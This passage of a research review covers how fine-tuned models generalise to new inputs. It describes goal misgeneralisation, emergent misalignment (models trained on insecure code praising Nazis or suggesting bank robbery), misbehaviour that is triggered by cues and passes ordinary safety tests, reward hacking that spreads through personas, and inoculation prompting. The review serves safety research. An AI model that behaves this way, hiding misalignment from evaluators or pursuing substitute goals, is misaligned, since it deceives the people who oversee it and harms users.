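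Each model of the size Shao and colleagues used took about 6,100 hours on one graphics processor, so six would take about 37,000, a modest amount of computing for a large laboratory. But models of that size trained on ordinary web text are poor at maths, and if $A$ is close to zero in every condition, $T$ is meaningless. The collection would need a lot of extra English maths, or the test would have to use very simple problems.

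Removing the French maths would be harder than paying for the training. If 1% of 60 billion French tokens is maths, a filter that catches 99% of it still leaves six million tokens, or 30,000 problems of 200 tokens each. Since no filter is perfect, researchers could leave in several known amounts of French maths and see whether accuracy falls steadily or collapses as the amount approaches zero.

They would also have to decide what counts as maths. A strict filter that removed every number from the French stories would give the model little chance to learn the French number words. A looser filter would keep those words but also let through some simple arithmetic, such as a character paying for two loaves and counting her change. Running the experiment with both filters would show how much the transfer depends on numbers in the stories.

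The researchers should write the test problems in two forms, one with digits and one with number words, and record the language in which each model reasons. If a model solved "7 × 8" in a French sentence but failed on "sept rangées de huit", its success would depend mostly on the digits that English and French share.

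## How behaviour learned in fine-tuning extends to new situations

Developers fine-tune a language model on thousands of situations, but people use it in millions of others. The developers rely on the model to follow instructions, tell the truth and refuse dangerous requests in situations nobody has checked, so the value of fine-tuning depends on how the learned behaviour extends to out-of-distribution inputs.

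*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports an encouraging early result. InstructGPT could follow instructions in other languages, even though almost all the instructions in its fine-tuning data were in English. OpenAI had made it from GPT-3, a 2020 language model that often continued a request instead of carrying it out, by fine-tuning on answers that people had written and then using reinforcement learning with a reward based on which answers people preferred. When asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, GPT-3 replied with three more story assignments, while InstructGPT wrote the story in French.

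The researchers chose the French story prompt as an illustration and did not measure how often InstructGPT succeeded at such tasks. They also noticed that it often answered in English when the instruction was in another language. GPT-3 could do such tasks too, with more careful prompting, so the fine-tuning probably made the model more likely to use a skill from pretraining when asked, rather than teaching it to write French stories. The habit of following instructions also extended to harmful requests. When the researchers asked for toxic text, InstructGPT's output was much more toxic than GPT-3's. Safety training, which teaches models to refuse harmful requests, carries over unevenly between languages, so good results in English do not guarantee good results in other languages.

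### Skill without the intended goal

A model that behaves badly on an OOD input may lack the necessary skill, or it may have the skill and use it for the wrong purpose. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) studied goal misgeneralisation, in which the skill carries over to a new environment but the intended goal does not. The researchers trained a network by reinforcement learning to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts on the left, avoids monsters and other obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the network still avoided the obstacles and ran to the right-hand end, generally ignoring the coin.

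Going right and going to the coin earned the same reward in training, so the reward could not distinguish between the two goals, just as the three filled cells could not distinguish between models $f$ and $g$. *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment with 100,000 training levels. The network reached the coin in 59.1% of the test levels, compared with 55.5% for a baseline player. The paper suggests the difference may only reflect the network's skill at avoiding obstacles.

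The word "goal" here describes behaviour and does not imply that the network wants anything. To decide whether a path $\tau$ through an environment looks goal-directed, Langosco and colleagues compare two probabilities:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_R p(\tau\mid R)\,\eta(R),\qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_d p(\tau\mid d)\,\eta(d).$$

$p_{\text{agt}}$ is the probability of the path if the player is pursuing some reward $R$, and $p_{\text{dev}}$ is its probability if the player is following an arbitrary rule $d$ for choosing moves. The weights $\eta$ are how plausible each reward or rule is beforehand. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when $p_{\text{agt}}$ is larger than $p_{\text{dev}}$ but the player earns little of the intended reward. In a small maze whose goal had moved, a path to the goal's old position was millions of times more probable if the player was pursuing a reward than if it was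 following an arbitrary rule. For a player that got stuck, the arbitrary rule was the better explanation.

More varied training reduced the problem. Putting the coin in a random place in 2% of the training levels made the network much more likely to seek it. In a replication described in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level was enough for the network to find it anywhere. But when the player had to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze, the network kept heading for the corner until the researchers varied the cheese's position over quite a large area.

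Langosco and colleagues expect networks to learn a substitute for the intended goal when the substitute is simpler or brings more frequent rewards. On this account, goal misgeneralisation is partly a result of simplicity bias. They also argue that this failure can be more dangerous than incompetence, because a capable system with the wrong goal can use its skills to bring about very bad outcomes.

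### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported a more surprising case, in work later published in *Nature*. They fine-tuned models, including GPT-4o, on 6,000 programming requests with answers that contained security flaws. The users had not asked for flaws, and the answers did not mention them. The fine-tuned models then sometimes gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. They praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment, where misalignment means that a model's behaviour conflicts with what people intend.

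They also ran two control conditions, which *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) summarises. Fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did fine-tuning on insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes. The effect therefore depended on the apparent reason for writing the insecure code as well as on the code itself.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) and extended it to bad advice in eight subjects, including health, law, car maintenance and maths. For each subject they generated 6,000 questions, with correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers. After fine-tuning, they asked the models 44 other questions and counted answers that showed an intent to harm or control people, or that promoted illegal or unethical acts. Fine-tuning on wrong answers produced misalignment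 in every subject. For example, a model fine-tuned on wrong advice about car maintenance suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly larger effect than obviously wrong ones, and correct answers did not produce misalignment.

A version of GPT-4o without safety training changed similarly, so losing safety training does not fully explain the effect. The effect also appeared when a grader rewarded a model for wrong answers during reinforcement learning. A reward is a single number that carries little information about how to misbehave, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the training draws on something already in the model.

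The size of the effect varies widely. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment by Edward Turner and colleagues in which a 14-billion-parameter model gave misaligned answers 40% of the time while almost always remaining coherent. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), the rate was only 4.5% for a 32-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on bad medical advice. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) questions whether the effect and its reversal are robust, and tests this by fine-tuning models alternately on good and bad financial advice. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out that ordinary safety tests, applied only after fine-tuning, would not distinguish new misbehaviour from faults the model already had.

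### A general character or a narrow rule

At least two rules fit the insecure code equally well. One is to be harmful in general, and the other is to be harmful only when writing code. Anna Soligo and colleagues argued in 2026 that the general rule is easier for a model to learn. This is the same choice as between $f$ and $g$, because the narrow rule needs an extra condition. A preference for general rules would help a model solve maths in French, but here it would make the model harmful outside programming.

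Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, varied the learning schedule to look for a model that fitted the narrow data as well as usual but behaved better elsewhere. They found no strong example. This is consistent with a bias towards learning the general rule, although a different training method might still lead to the narrow one.

Wang and colleagues looked for the general rule inside GPT-4o. They divided its activity into 2.1 million features, selected the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after fine-tuning on wrong answers, and strengthened each one in the original model. Of the ten features with the strongest effect on misalignment, the most powerful responded to quotations from morally dubious characters in pretraining texts, and they named it the "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and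 weakening it suppressed them in the fine-tuned models. Several of the other features responded to sarcasm.

These results suggest how the effect could arise. During pretraining, a model learns to write in the voices of many characters, including malicious ones. Making a malicious character more active raises the probability of the bad answers in the fine-tuning data, which lowers the training loss. But the same character gives bad advice on other subjects too. This explanation relies on shared representations, because the same feature has to affect answers about both programming and money. It also suggests why the general rule might be simpler, since the model has already learned the character and fine-tuning only has to make it more active.

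Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open-weight models. Strengthening a single feature raised the misalignment rate to as much as 62%. They searched a million web documents for the likely origins of these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

Strengthening a feature shows that it can cause misalignment, but not that one character accounts for all of it. Wang and colleagues found that the kind of misbehaviour depended on the training data. Models fine-tuned on insecure code more often expressed a desire for control, while those fine-tuned on wrong advice more often gave users harmful recommendations, and no single feature reproduced either pattern.

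### The objection from distance

Li and colleagues think that misbehaviour spreads to prompts that the model represents as similar to the training data, and that talk of an evil character obscures this more ordinary explanation. They took 822 prompts from real conversations, all of which a model could answer harmfully. Before fine-tuning, they measured the distance between each prompt's representation and the average representation of the fine-tuning data. They then fine-tuned the models and scored their answers for harmfulness.

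In all 12 combinations of model and dataset, closer prompts drew more harmful answers. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73, compared with only −0.07 before fine-tuning. The −0.73 figure probably overstates how well distance predicts harmful answers to a single prompt, because the researchers averaged scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the best layer's result. For the advice datasets, closer prompts also tended to be more open-ended, which may make harmful answers easier to give, but openness did not explain the pattern for insecure code.

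In another experiment, researchers changed the form of the training data but kept the content. For example, they rewrote bad medical advice as computer code and insecure code as advice about programming. On average, models fine-tuned on the code versions gave about half as many misaligned answers as models fine-tuned on the same content written as advice. The test questions were conversational, so this result fits the idea that misbehaviour spreads more easily to inputs similar to the training data.

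Li and colleagues also tested whether different datasets move a model in the same internal direction. In one model, the directions for bad medical and financial advice were similar (cosine similarity 0.77), while those for bad medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04). Removing the medical direction from the model fine-tuned on bad medical advice lowered its misalignment rate from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing the insecure-code direction raised the rate to 15.3%.

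This is strong evidence against a single direction for misalignment in every model, but weaker evidence against explanations based on characters. When the researchers instead told models to act evil, they found no consistent relation between distance and harmfulness, and concluded that fine-tuning does not simply install a general evil character. But fine-tuning could still strengthen several characters, each more active on prompts that resemble the training data.

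In an experiment in *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), researchers first trained a model to behave the same way when told to play a particular character as it would under its default instruction. This brought the character closer to the default one. They then trained the model to exploit flaws in how a task is scored, using the same instruction to play the character. For a character called Competitor, a measure of how closely this cheating stayed confined to the training context was 34.6 points without the first stage of training and 2.0 with it, meaning the cheating spread more after the first stage. Across all nine conditions tested, behaviour learned in a context closer to the default spread more widely.

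### Misbehaviour that needs a cue

Developers rarely fine-tune on bad examples alone. When the data also includes good examples, a model that is always harmful gets those wrong, so a model that is harmful only under certain conditions has a lower training loss. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) shows that models can learn this conditional behaviour and so appear safe in ordinary tests.

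Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The rest were for harmless dishes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard test questions. But when the researchers changed "I feel bored on a road trip" to "I feel bored on a fishing trip", 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. A cue linked to fish in the training data had triggered misbehaviour that went beyond poisonous recipes.

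Researchers also fine-tuned models on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. When 20% of the examples were insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions. The rate rose to 22.3% when GPT-4o was instructed to write its answer inside Python code, and GPT-4.1's rate under the same instruction was 31.2%. Some misalignment remained even when only 5% of the examples were insecure code.

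Later fine-tuning on good examples can also hide misalignment. Wang and colleagues found that about 120 examples of secure code lowered a misaligned model's score to 0.1%, and that correct health advice lowered it to 0.5%. But the model trained on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one trained on secure code. Dubiński and colleagues found that programming cues could still bring out misalignment after 10,000 good examples. They also retested the educational control from the original study, and GPT-4.1 became misaligned there too when given cues from the training prompts. Giving an innocent reason for the flawed code had therefore limited the effect without removing it.

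### Changing the instruction during training

Developers can use this dependence on context to limit what a model learns. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) train a model with an instruction to show the unwanted trait, then leave the instruction out when people use the model. In one experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. After ordinary fine-tuning, it showed both traits on unrelated prompts. When every training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model replied in English without that instruction, but still often used capitals. With an instruction to use capitals instead, it learned to reply in Spanish with normal capitalisation.

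They suggest that the instruction makes the trait less surprising, so training has less reason to change the model as a whole. A simplified calculation shows how this could work. Suppose that a single score $z$ determines the probability $q=1/(1+e^{-z})$ of a Spanish reply. The training penalty is $-\log q$, and its slope is

$$\frac{d(-\log q)}{dz}=-(1-q).$$

If a Spanish reply has a probability of 0.001 without the instruction, the push to raise $z$ is 0.999. If the instruction raises the probability to 0.95, the push falls to 0.05, about 20 times weaker. Capitals are still unlikely under this instruction, so the model still learns to use them.

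Putting the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before the training examples greatly reduced emergent misalignment from insecure code and from two other datasets. One of those two contained unusual tastes in art and music and nothing obviously harmful. The models still showed the narrow trait they had learned when the instruction was removed, so changing the training context can keep fine-tuning's effects narrow.

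The meaning of the instruction mattered. In the test with insecure code, a similarly worded instruction that did not mention flaws had no protective effect. In another test, the researchers first taught a model that Bob speaks Spanish. "You are Bob" then worked about as well as a direct instruction to speak Spanish. The method seems to depend on the behaviour the model already associates with an instruction. But the effect was weaker in a similar test with Alice, who used capitals, and this explanation does not account for the difference.

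Inoculation makes a trait less common by default but does not remove it. Dubiński and colleagues found that misalignment could return when the model was given the instruction used in training, a harmless instruction of similar form, or even one with the opposite meaning. The problem was smaller, but still present, when the model had generated its own training answers or when the data included written reasoning. This matters in practice because Anthropic, they report, has used inoculation when training its own models with reinforcement learning. Tan and colleagues tested only supervised fine-tuning. They also found that inoculating GPT-4.1 against Spanish made it learn to write in capital letters less well.

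Later work has begun to identify which prompts bring a trait back. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that these prompts produced internal states close to those of the inoculated training context, and that this similarity predicted the trait's return better than similarity in wording or meaning did. The evidence is correlational and covers two behaviours in one family of models. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) reports that a more selective version of inoculation prompting let through less of the unwanted trait in all 36 comparisons on prompts that did not ask for it, although three differences were too small to be conclusive.

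### Whether good behaviour spreads as readily

If a model extends bad behaviour from a narrow set of examples, it might extend good behaviour too. *Some generalizations of emergent misalignment*, preliminary work for Barak's AI safety course at Harvard, reports that fine-tuning on well-behaved answers about bioethics also improved answers about environmental policy. Specific moral outlooks may spread as well. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) describes models that learned to refuse harmful requests for consequentialist reasons (those based on an action's results) and then endorsed consequentialist views more broadly.

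*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) reports a larger test. The researchers replaced 5% of a realistic reinforcement-learning mixture with tasks that rewarded beneficial traits, and compared the result with a model given the same amount of training on the usual mixture. The score on their own test of these traits rose from 0.406 to 0.607. The model also did better across external alignment tests and on a test of deceptive tool use, even though its training had not specifically covered good behaviour when using tools.

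These results show that good behaviour can spread, but not that it spreads as easily as bad behaviour. The reinforcement-learning experiment trained several beneficial traits, whereas the insecure-code experiments trained one narrow task. A model that already behaves well on most questions also has little room to improve, and good examples may only strengthen what it learned in earlier training. This could explain why so few good examples reversed emergent misalignment in Wang and colleagues' tests. A fair comparison would need good and bad examples of similar breadth and a model that starts equally far from both kinds of behaviour.

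Good behaviour learned earlier may not protect a model from later bad examples. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) compares models whose pretraining data portrayed AI differently, including one trained on extra material about well-behaved AI. These differences affected how often the models misbehaved at first, but all became misaligned after fine-tuning on bad medical, financial or sporting advice.

Documents used earlier in training can have more influence when later training does not oppose them. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents that discussed a written description of how the model should behave, then gave them the usual fine-tuning for good behaviour. Two models with identical fine-tuning could adopt different values in new situations, depending on which description the earlier documents had discussed.

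## Whether behaviour on new inputs can be predicted

Models trained on the same data can behave differently on OOD inputs. A good explanation of OOD generalisation would let researchers predict these differences before testing, and they could then compare the five explanations by how accurate the resulting predictions are.

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, an early pretrained language model, to judge whether one sentence implies another. The copies differed only in the order of the training pairs and the starting parameters of the final layer. On new pairs from the same collection, all 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8%.

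The researchers then used HANS, a set of sentence pairs that tests whether a model relies on shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words, although "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". On pairs that swap subject and object, the copies' accuracy ranged from 0.0% to 66.2%, where guessing would score 50%. The copies were fairly consistent on five of the six main categories in HANS, and most of the variation came from the sixth, which contains pairs for which this shortcut gives the wrong answer. McCoy and colleagues suggest that many solutions fit the training data about equally well and that BERT's inductive bias is too weak to reliably determine which one it learns.

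Larger models have not clearly solved the problem. *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly* (2023) cites a comparison in which GPT-3 did about as well on HANS as RoBERTa, a much smaller model. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025), Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues fine-tuned models with up to 32 billion parameters on 128 sentence pairs. The largest models in two families averaged 59.3% and 61.5% on HANS, with spreads of ±6.2 and ±7.4 points over three runs. Their in-distribution scores varied about as much or more, so these results do not cleanly replicate the BERT result.

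Larger models are not always more stable to train either. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports fine-tuning two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each on another task. The standard deviation of the error rate was 0.8 points for the smaller model and 2.2 for the larger, even on ordinary test examples. Pretraining seems more stable. *PolyPythias* (2025) compares 50 pretraining runs of models with 14 to 410 million parameters and finds mostly consistent behaviour, with a few outliers. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) found that larger models' predictions became more similar across seeds again late in training, but smaller models' predictions did not. Predictions agreed less on rare words, where models have fewer examples to learn from.

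### Accuracy on the line

In-distribution scores could not show which copy of BERT would do well on HANS, because they were almost identical. When models differ more in ordinary accuracy, those scores can be surprisingly informative. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, compared in-distribution and OOD accuracy for more than 3,000 models, mostly image classifiers. They rescaled both with the probit transform $\Phi^{-1}$, which converts a percentage into the point on a standard bell curve that has that percentage of the area to its left. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84.1% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. On many pairs of datasets, the models then fell close to a straight line:

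$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{OOD accuracy})\approx\alpha+\beta\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{in-distribution accuracy}).$$

Suppose $\alpha=-0.5$ and $\beta=1$. A model with an in-distribution accuracy of 84.1% is at 1 on the rescaled axis, so the line predicts 0.5 on the OOD test, which is an accuracy of 69.1%. A model with 97.7% is at 2, and the line predicts 1.5, or 93.3%. A gain of 14 percentage points on the in-distribution test goes with a gain of 24 on the OOD test.

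One comparison used a collection of small photographs and a newer collection of the same ten kinds of object. The line accounted for 99.7% of the variation among 1,060 models. Changing a model's size, training time or amount of data moved it along the line but not off it. Even nearest-neighbour methods, which copy the answers of the most similar training examples, followed the same line as neural networks. The line can therefore give a good forecast without explaining why a model generalises.

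In-distribution accuracy does not always predict OOD accuracy. On tissue images from a hospital not in the training data, models with an in-distribution accuracy of 95% had OOD accuracies from about 50% to 95%. Adding random noise to photographs also weakened the relation between the two accuracies. *Deconstructing Distributions* (2022) describes a set of 1,000 correctly labelled images on which models with higher in-distribution accuracy do worse, although fine-tuned versions of CLIP did not show this reversal. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that wrong training labels can cause a reversal when the inputs also contain many irrelevant features. That reversal resembles the switch to source patterns in Marty and colleagues' experiment.

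Fitting a line normally requires testing several models on OOD inputs with known answers. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) describes a way to do it without those answers. When accuracies follow a line, the rate at which two models give the same answer follows nearly the same line. Researchers can measure this agreement without knowing the right answers and use it to estimate $\alpha$ and $\beta$. On the hospital images, neither accuracy nor agreement followed a line, so researchers could have seen from agreement alone that they shouldn't trust the forecast.

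### The line in language models

*Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) reports that language models fine-tuned for question answering fell on one line, even when they came from different pretrained models. Boglioni and colleagues asked whether a model that beats the score predicted from its in-distribution performance on one OOD test also does so on others. They saved each model at several points in fine-tuning, predicted its OOD scores from its in-distribution score at each point, and correlated the differences between actual and predicted scores across tests.

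One study found no consistent relation between models' scores on different out-of-distribution (OOD) tests. Scores on the same two tests could be positively correlated for one model and negatively correlated for another, and the correlations were no stronger in larger models. One model with 30 billion parameters averaged 86.0% on one unfamiliar set of sentence pairs but 49.7%, no better than guessing, on another. All the tests concerned relations between two sentences, so results might differ for other tasks. Still, the finding is a good reason not to infer general OOD ability from a single test.

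Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, applied the line to how behaviour learned in fine-tuning spreads. They trained five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on bad advice in one subject and measured how often each gave unsafe advice in that subject and in others. They did the same for flattery. When they analysed the five models together, a line accounted for at least 90% of the variation for each of the 14 pairs of subjects in their main comparison.

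It was harder to forecast the behaviour of a model left out of the calculation. The median $R^2$, which is 1 for a perfect forecast, was 0.94 for flattery but 0.67 for unsafe advice. In one model, unsafe medical advice rose much more slowly with unsafe advice on extreme sports than it did in the others, with a slope of 0.16 compared with 0.39 to 0.66.

The choice of which layers to train changed the slope much more than ordinary settings such as weight decay did. For unsafe medical and do-it-yourself advice, the slope was 0.63 when only the first three layers were trained and 0.37 when only the last three were. For flattery, the choice of layers hardly mattered. When the researchers instead left one model's parameters alone and pushed its internal activity towards unsafe answers, the middle layers had the strongest effect and the slope did not fall with depth. This is some evidence against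 the idea that the slopes for unsafe advice differed because early layers hold representations that many subjects share.

### Forecasts from a model's internals

Even when two models have the same in-distribution accuracy, their internal activity might reveal which rule each has learned. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* with 270 small Transformers that classified rows of brackets. In training, every acceptable row had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and was properly nested, while every unacceptable row failed both conditions. The models could therefore reach full accuracy by counting brackets or by checking the nesting. The OOD rows, such as "())(", had equal numbers but were not properly nested, so a model that counted would accept them and one that checked nesting would reject them.

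All the networks reached at least 99% accuracy on ordinary rows, but 24% of the networks accepted every out-of-distribution (OOD) row and 10% rejected at least nine in ten. Some networks that differed only in their random seed had OOD accuracies more than 90 percentage points apart.

Using only ordinary rows, the researchers looked for attention heads that singled out the positions where more brackets had closed than opened. Of the two- and three-layer networks with such a head, 96% mostly followed the nesting rule on OOD rows. About a third of the networks that followed the rule had no such head. The researchers then tested forecasts on new networks, scoring them by the probability of ranking a randomly chosen nesting network above a randomly chosen other one, so guessing scores 0.5. Forecasts based on these heads scored 0.85, while forecasts based only on the number of layers, the number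 of heads and the strength of weight decay scored 0.95. When the new networks had a combination of depth and weight decay absent from the forecasting data, forecasts based on these settings scored 0.54 and those based on the heads scored 0.73.

A feature of a network can predict that it will follow a rule without helping it apply that rule. One type of attention head predicted that networks would follow the nesting rule, but disrupting attention in networks with these heads made them follow it more often, so the heads hindered the rule. The location of a predictive feature may also vary between copies of a model. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) found that copies of a small language model learned to interpret ambiguous words in much the same way, but their most important attention heads were in different layers.

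Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, got their best predictions from parts of a model that affect its answers. They studied Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. In one task, the model reads that Anna and Ben went out and Ben gave a book to someone, and has to continue with "Anna". Earlier work had identified an internal component that records which of the two names is correct. The researchers copied this component's values from the model's processing of a new question into its processing of questions that it answered correctly. If the outputs changed as expected, the researchers predicted that the model's answer to the new question was right.

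Using names from another language lowered the model's accuracy from 98% to 83%. The method almost always ranked right answers above wrong ones, scoring 0.997 on the same kind of scale, compared with 0.767 for the model's own confidence. The method performed best in eight of ten out-of-distribution settings. On one instruction-following task with longer prompts, however, the model's confidence scored higher, at 0.931 compared with 0.860 for the method.

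The two studies are compatible because they predict different things. The bracket experiment predicts which rule a network will follow on a whole kind of input, while the Llama method predicts whether the model's answer to a particular question is right, once that question is available. The Llama method also requires researchers to know how the model solves the task. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) says that detecting generalisation failures is still a significant challenge for research on model internals.

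### Forecasts from the training data

Developers would benefit most from a forecast before training. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) presents a method for predicting unintended changes in behaviour that a dataset would cause. In one test, the method correctly predicted the direction of the change but badly underestimated its size, giving a rate of 23.2% when the rate after fine-tuning was 63.4%. Searches for suspicious words or meanings in the data detected nothing. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) tests forecasts of broad misalignment from datasets of 1,000 examples. Removing data based on these forecasts often reduced misalignment on multiple-choice questions, but it was unclear whether behaviour improved in more open-ended tests.

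A forecast of how fine-tuning will change a model can also be accurate without capturing much about the particular training task. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) used a model's parameters before fine-tuning to estimate how far training on insecure code would shift its responses to each prompt. The estimates correlated with the actual shifts at about 0.79. But estimates made for one training task predicted the shifts from another nearly as well, so they mostly identified prompts on which responses shift easily.

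*Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (Hunter, Terry and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison of forecasts. The researchers strengthened 24 traits, such as cooperation or power-seeking, one at a time in three models and measured the effect on the other traits. They then ranked these side effects and compared the ranking with several forecasts.

| Basis for predicting the side effects of fine-tuning | Rank correlation |
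|---|---|
| The same fine-tuning on other models | 0.71 |
| Telling the same model to show the trait | 0.58 |
| Links between traits in human psychology | 0.32 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, given the trait definitions | up to 0.35 |

Running nearly the same experiment on another model gave the best forecast, and forecasts based on reasoning did much worse. For example, fine-tuning for cooperation made models more willing to comply with harmful requests, the opposite of what one would expect from human psychology. The researchers conclude that generalisation remains hard to predict.

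### What the five explanations predict

Most of these forecasts rely on earlier measurements and do not depend on an explanation of why models generalise. The table shows what the explanations predict in four cases. These predictions were derived for this report, not taken from published results. In the two language cases, the model has read stories but no maths in the language, and the maths problems write numbers as words. The model has seen the unfamiliar script only in those stories. In the shortcut case, a cue that works in training fails in the test.

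| Explanation | French maths, no bilingual text | Language in an unfamiliar script | Shortcut in the training data | Longer chain than any seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplicity | Succeeds if the stories already teach number words | Less likely than French, since an exception for the script is easy to describe | Uses the shortcut if it is simpler and about as accurate | Succeeds if the simplest rule works at every length |
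| Invariance | Succeeds if the model relies only on meaning | Same as French | Avoids the shortcut if its reliability varied between environments | Succeeds if the model relies on a step rule that holds at every length |
| Recombination | Succeeds if the model can pass French quantities to its arithmetic | Same as French, if it reads the language equally well | Fails if the shortcut replaced practice of a needed skill | Succeeds at first, then declines as mistakes build up |
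| Shared representations | Succeeds if number words are interchangeable between languages | Worse than French, with fewer shared tokens | Fails if the cue affects the representation the answer depends on | Succeeds while each step is encoded like those in training |
| Breadth of data | Poor, unless similar examples remain | Worse than French, with fewer similar examples | Fails unless some examples contradict the cue | Declines with distance from the training chains |

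### Why the results do not choose between them

The explanations overlap. If a model solved the French problems, a supporter of simplicity could say that one arithmetic rule is shorter than two. Others could credit a shared representation of numbers, or the combination of French with arithmetic, and all three explanations could describe the same circuit. Broad training data may produce such a circuit. Li and Webb's finding that networks trained with a larger vocabulary resisted a shortcut is consistent with explanations based on either breadth or simplicity.

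The predictions differ more clearly in the script column. Researchers could respell all the French text in an invented alphabet and change nothing else. If the model still read French equally well, recombination predicts the same maths score, while shared representations predicts a lower one. Blum and colleagues' experiment with capital letters points towards shared representations, but it tested invented facts rather than a skill. Breadth makes no definite prediction until someone decides whether respelling takes the French problems further from the English ones.

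The other explanations are similarly hard to measure. In the bracket experiment, weight decay made networks with one or three layers more likely to count and networks with two layers more likely to check nesting. If weight decay favours simple rules, then which rule is simpler depends on the number of layers. Broad measures of shared representations can mislead, as Riemenschneider and Frank's arithmetic networks showed. Researchers have to choose the environments before they can apply invariance, and they have to decide what counts as a separate skill before they can apply recombination. Anyone who makes these choices after the test can make either explanation fit almost any result. The leading models' training data are secret, so outsiders cannot measure how broad the data are.

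Researchers can settle such choices in advance when they design the task and train hundreds of networks, but results from small synthetic models may not hold for large ones. Li and colleagues expect the role of a single attention head to be harder to isolate in a larger model, and useful signs to be harder to find when nobody knows the possible rules beforehand. Researchers also can't afford to pretrain a leading language model 270 times to see which outcomes depend on chance. Model size may also affect the results, which is one possible reason why Gaber and colleagues and Piratla and colleagues reached such different conclusions about facts learned in one language.
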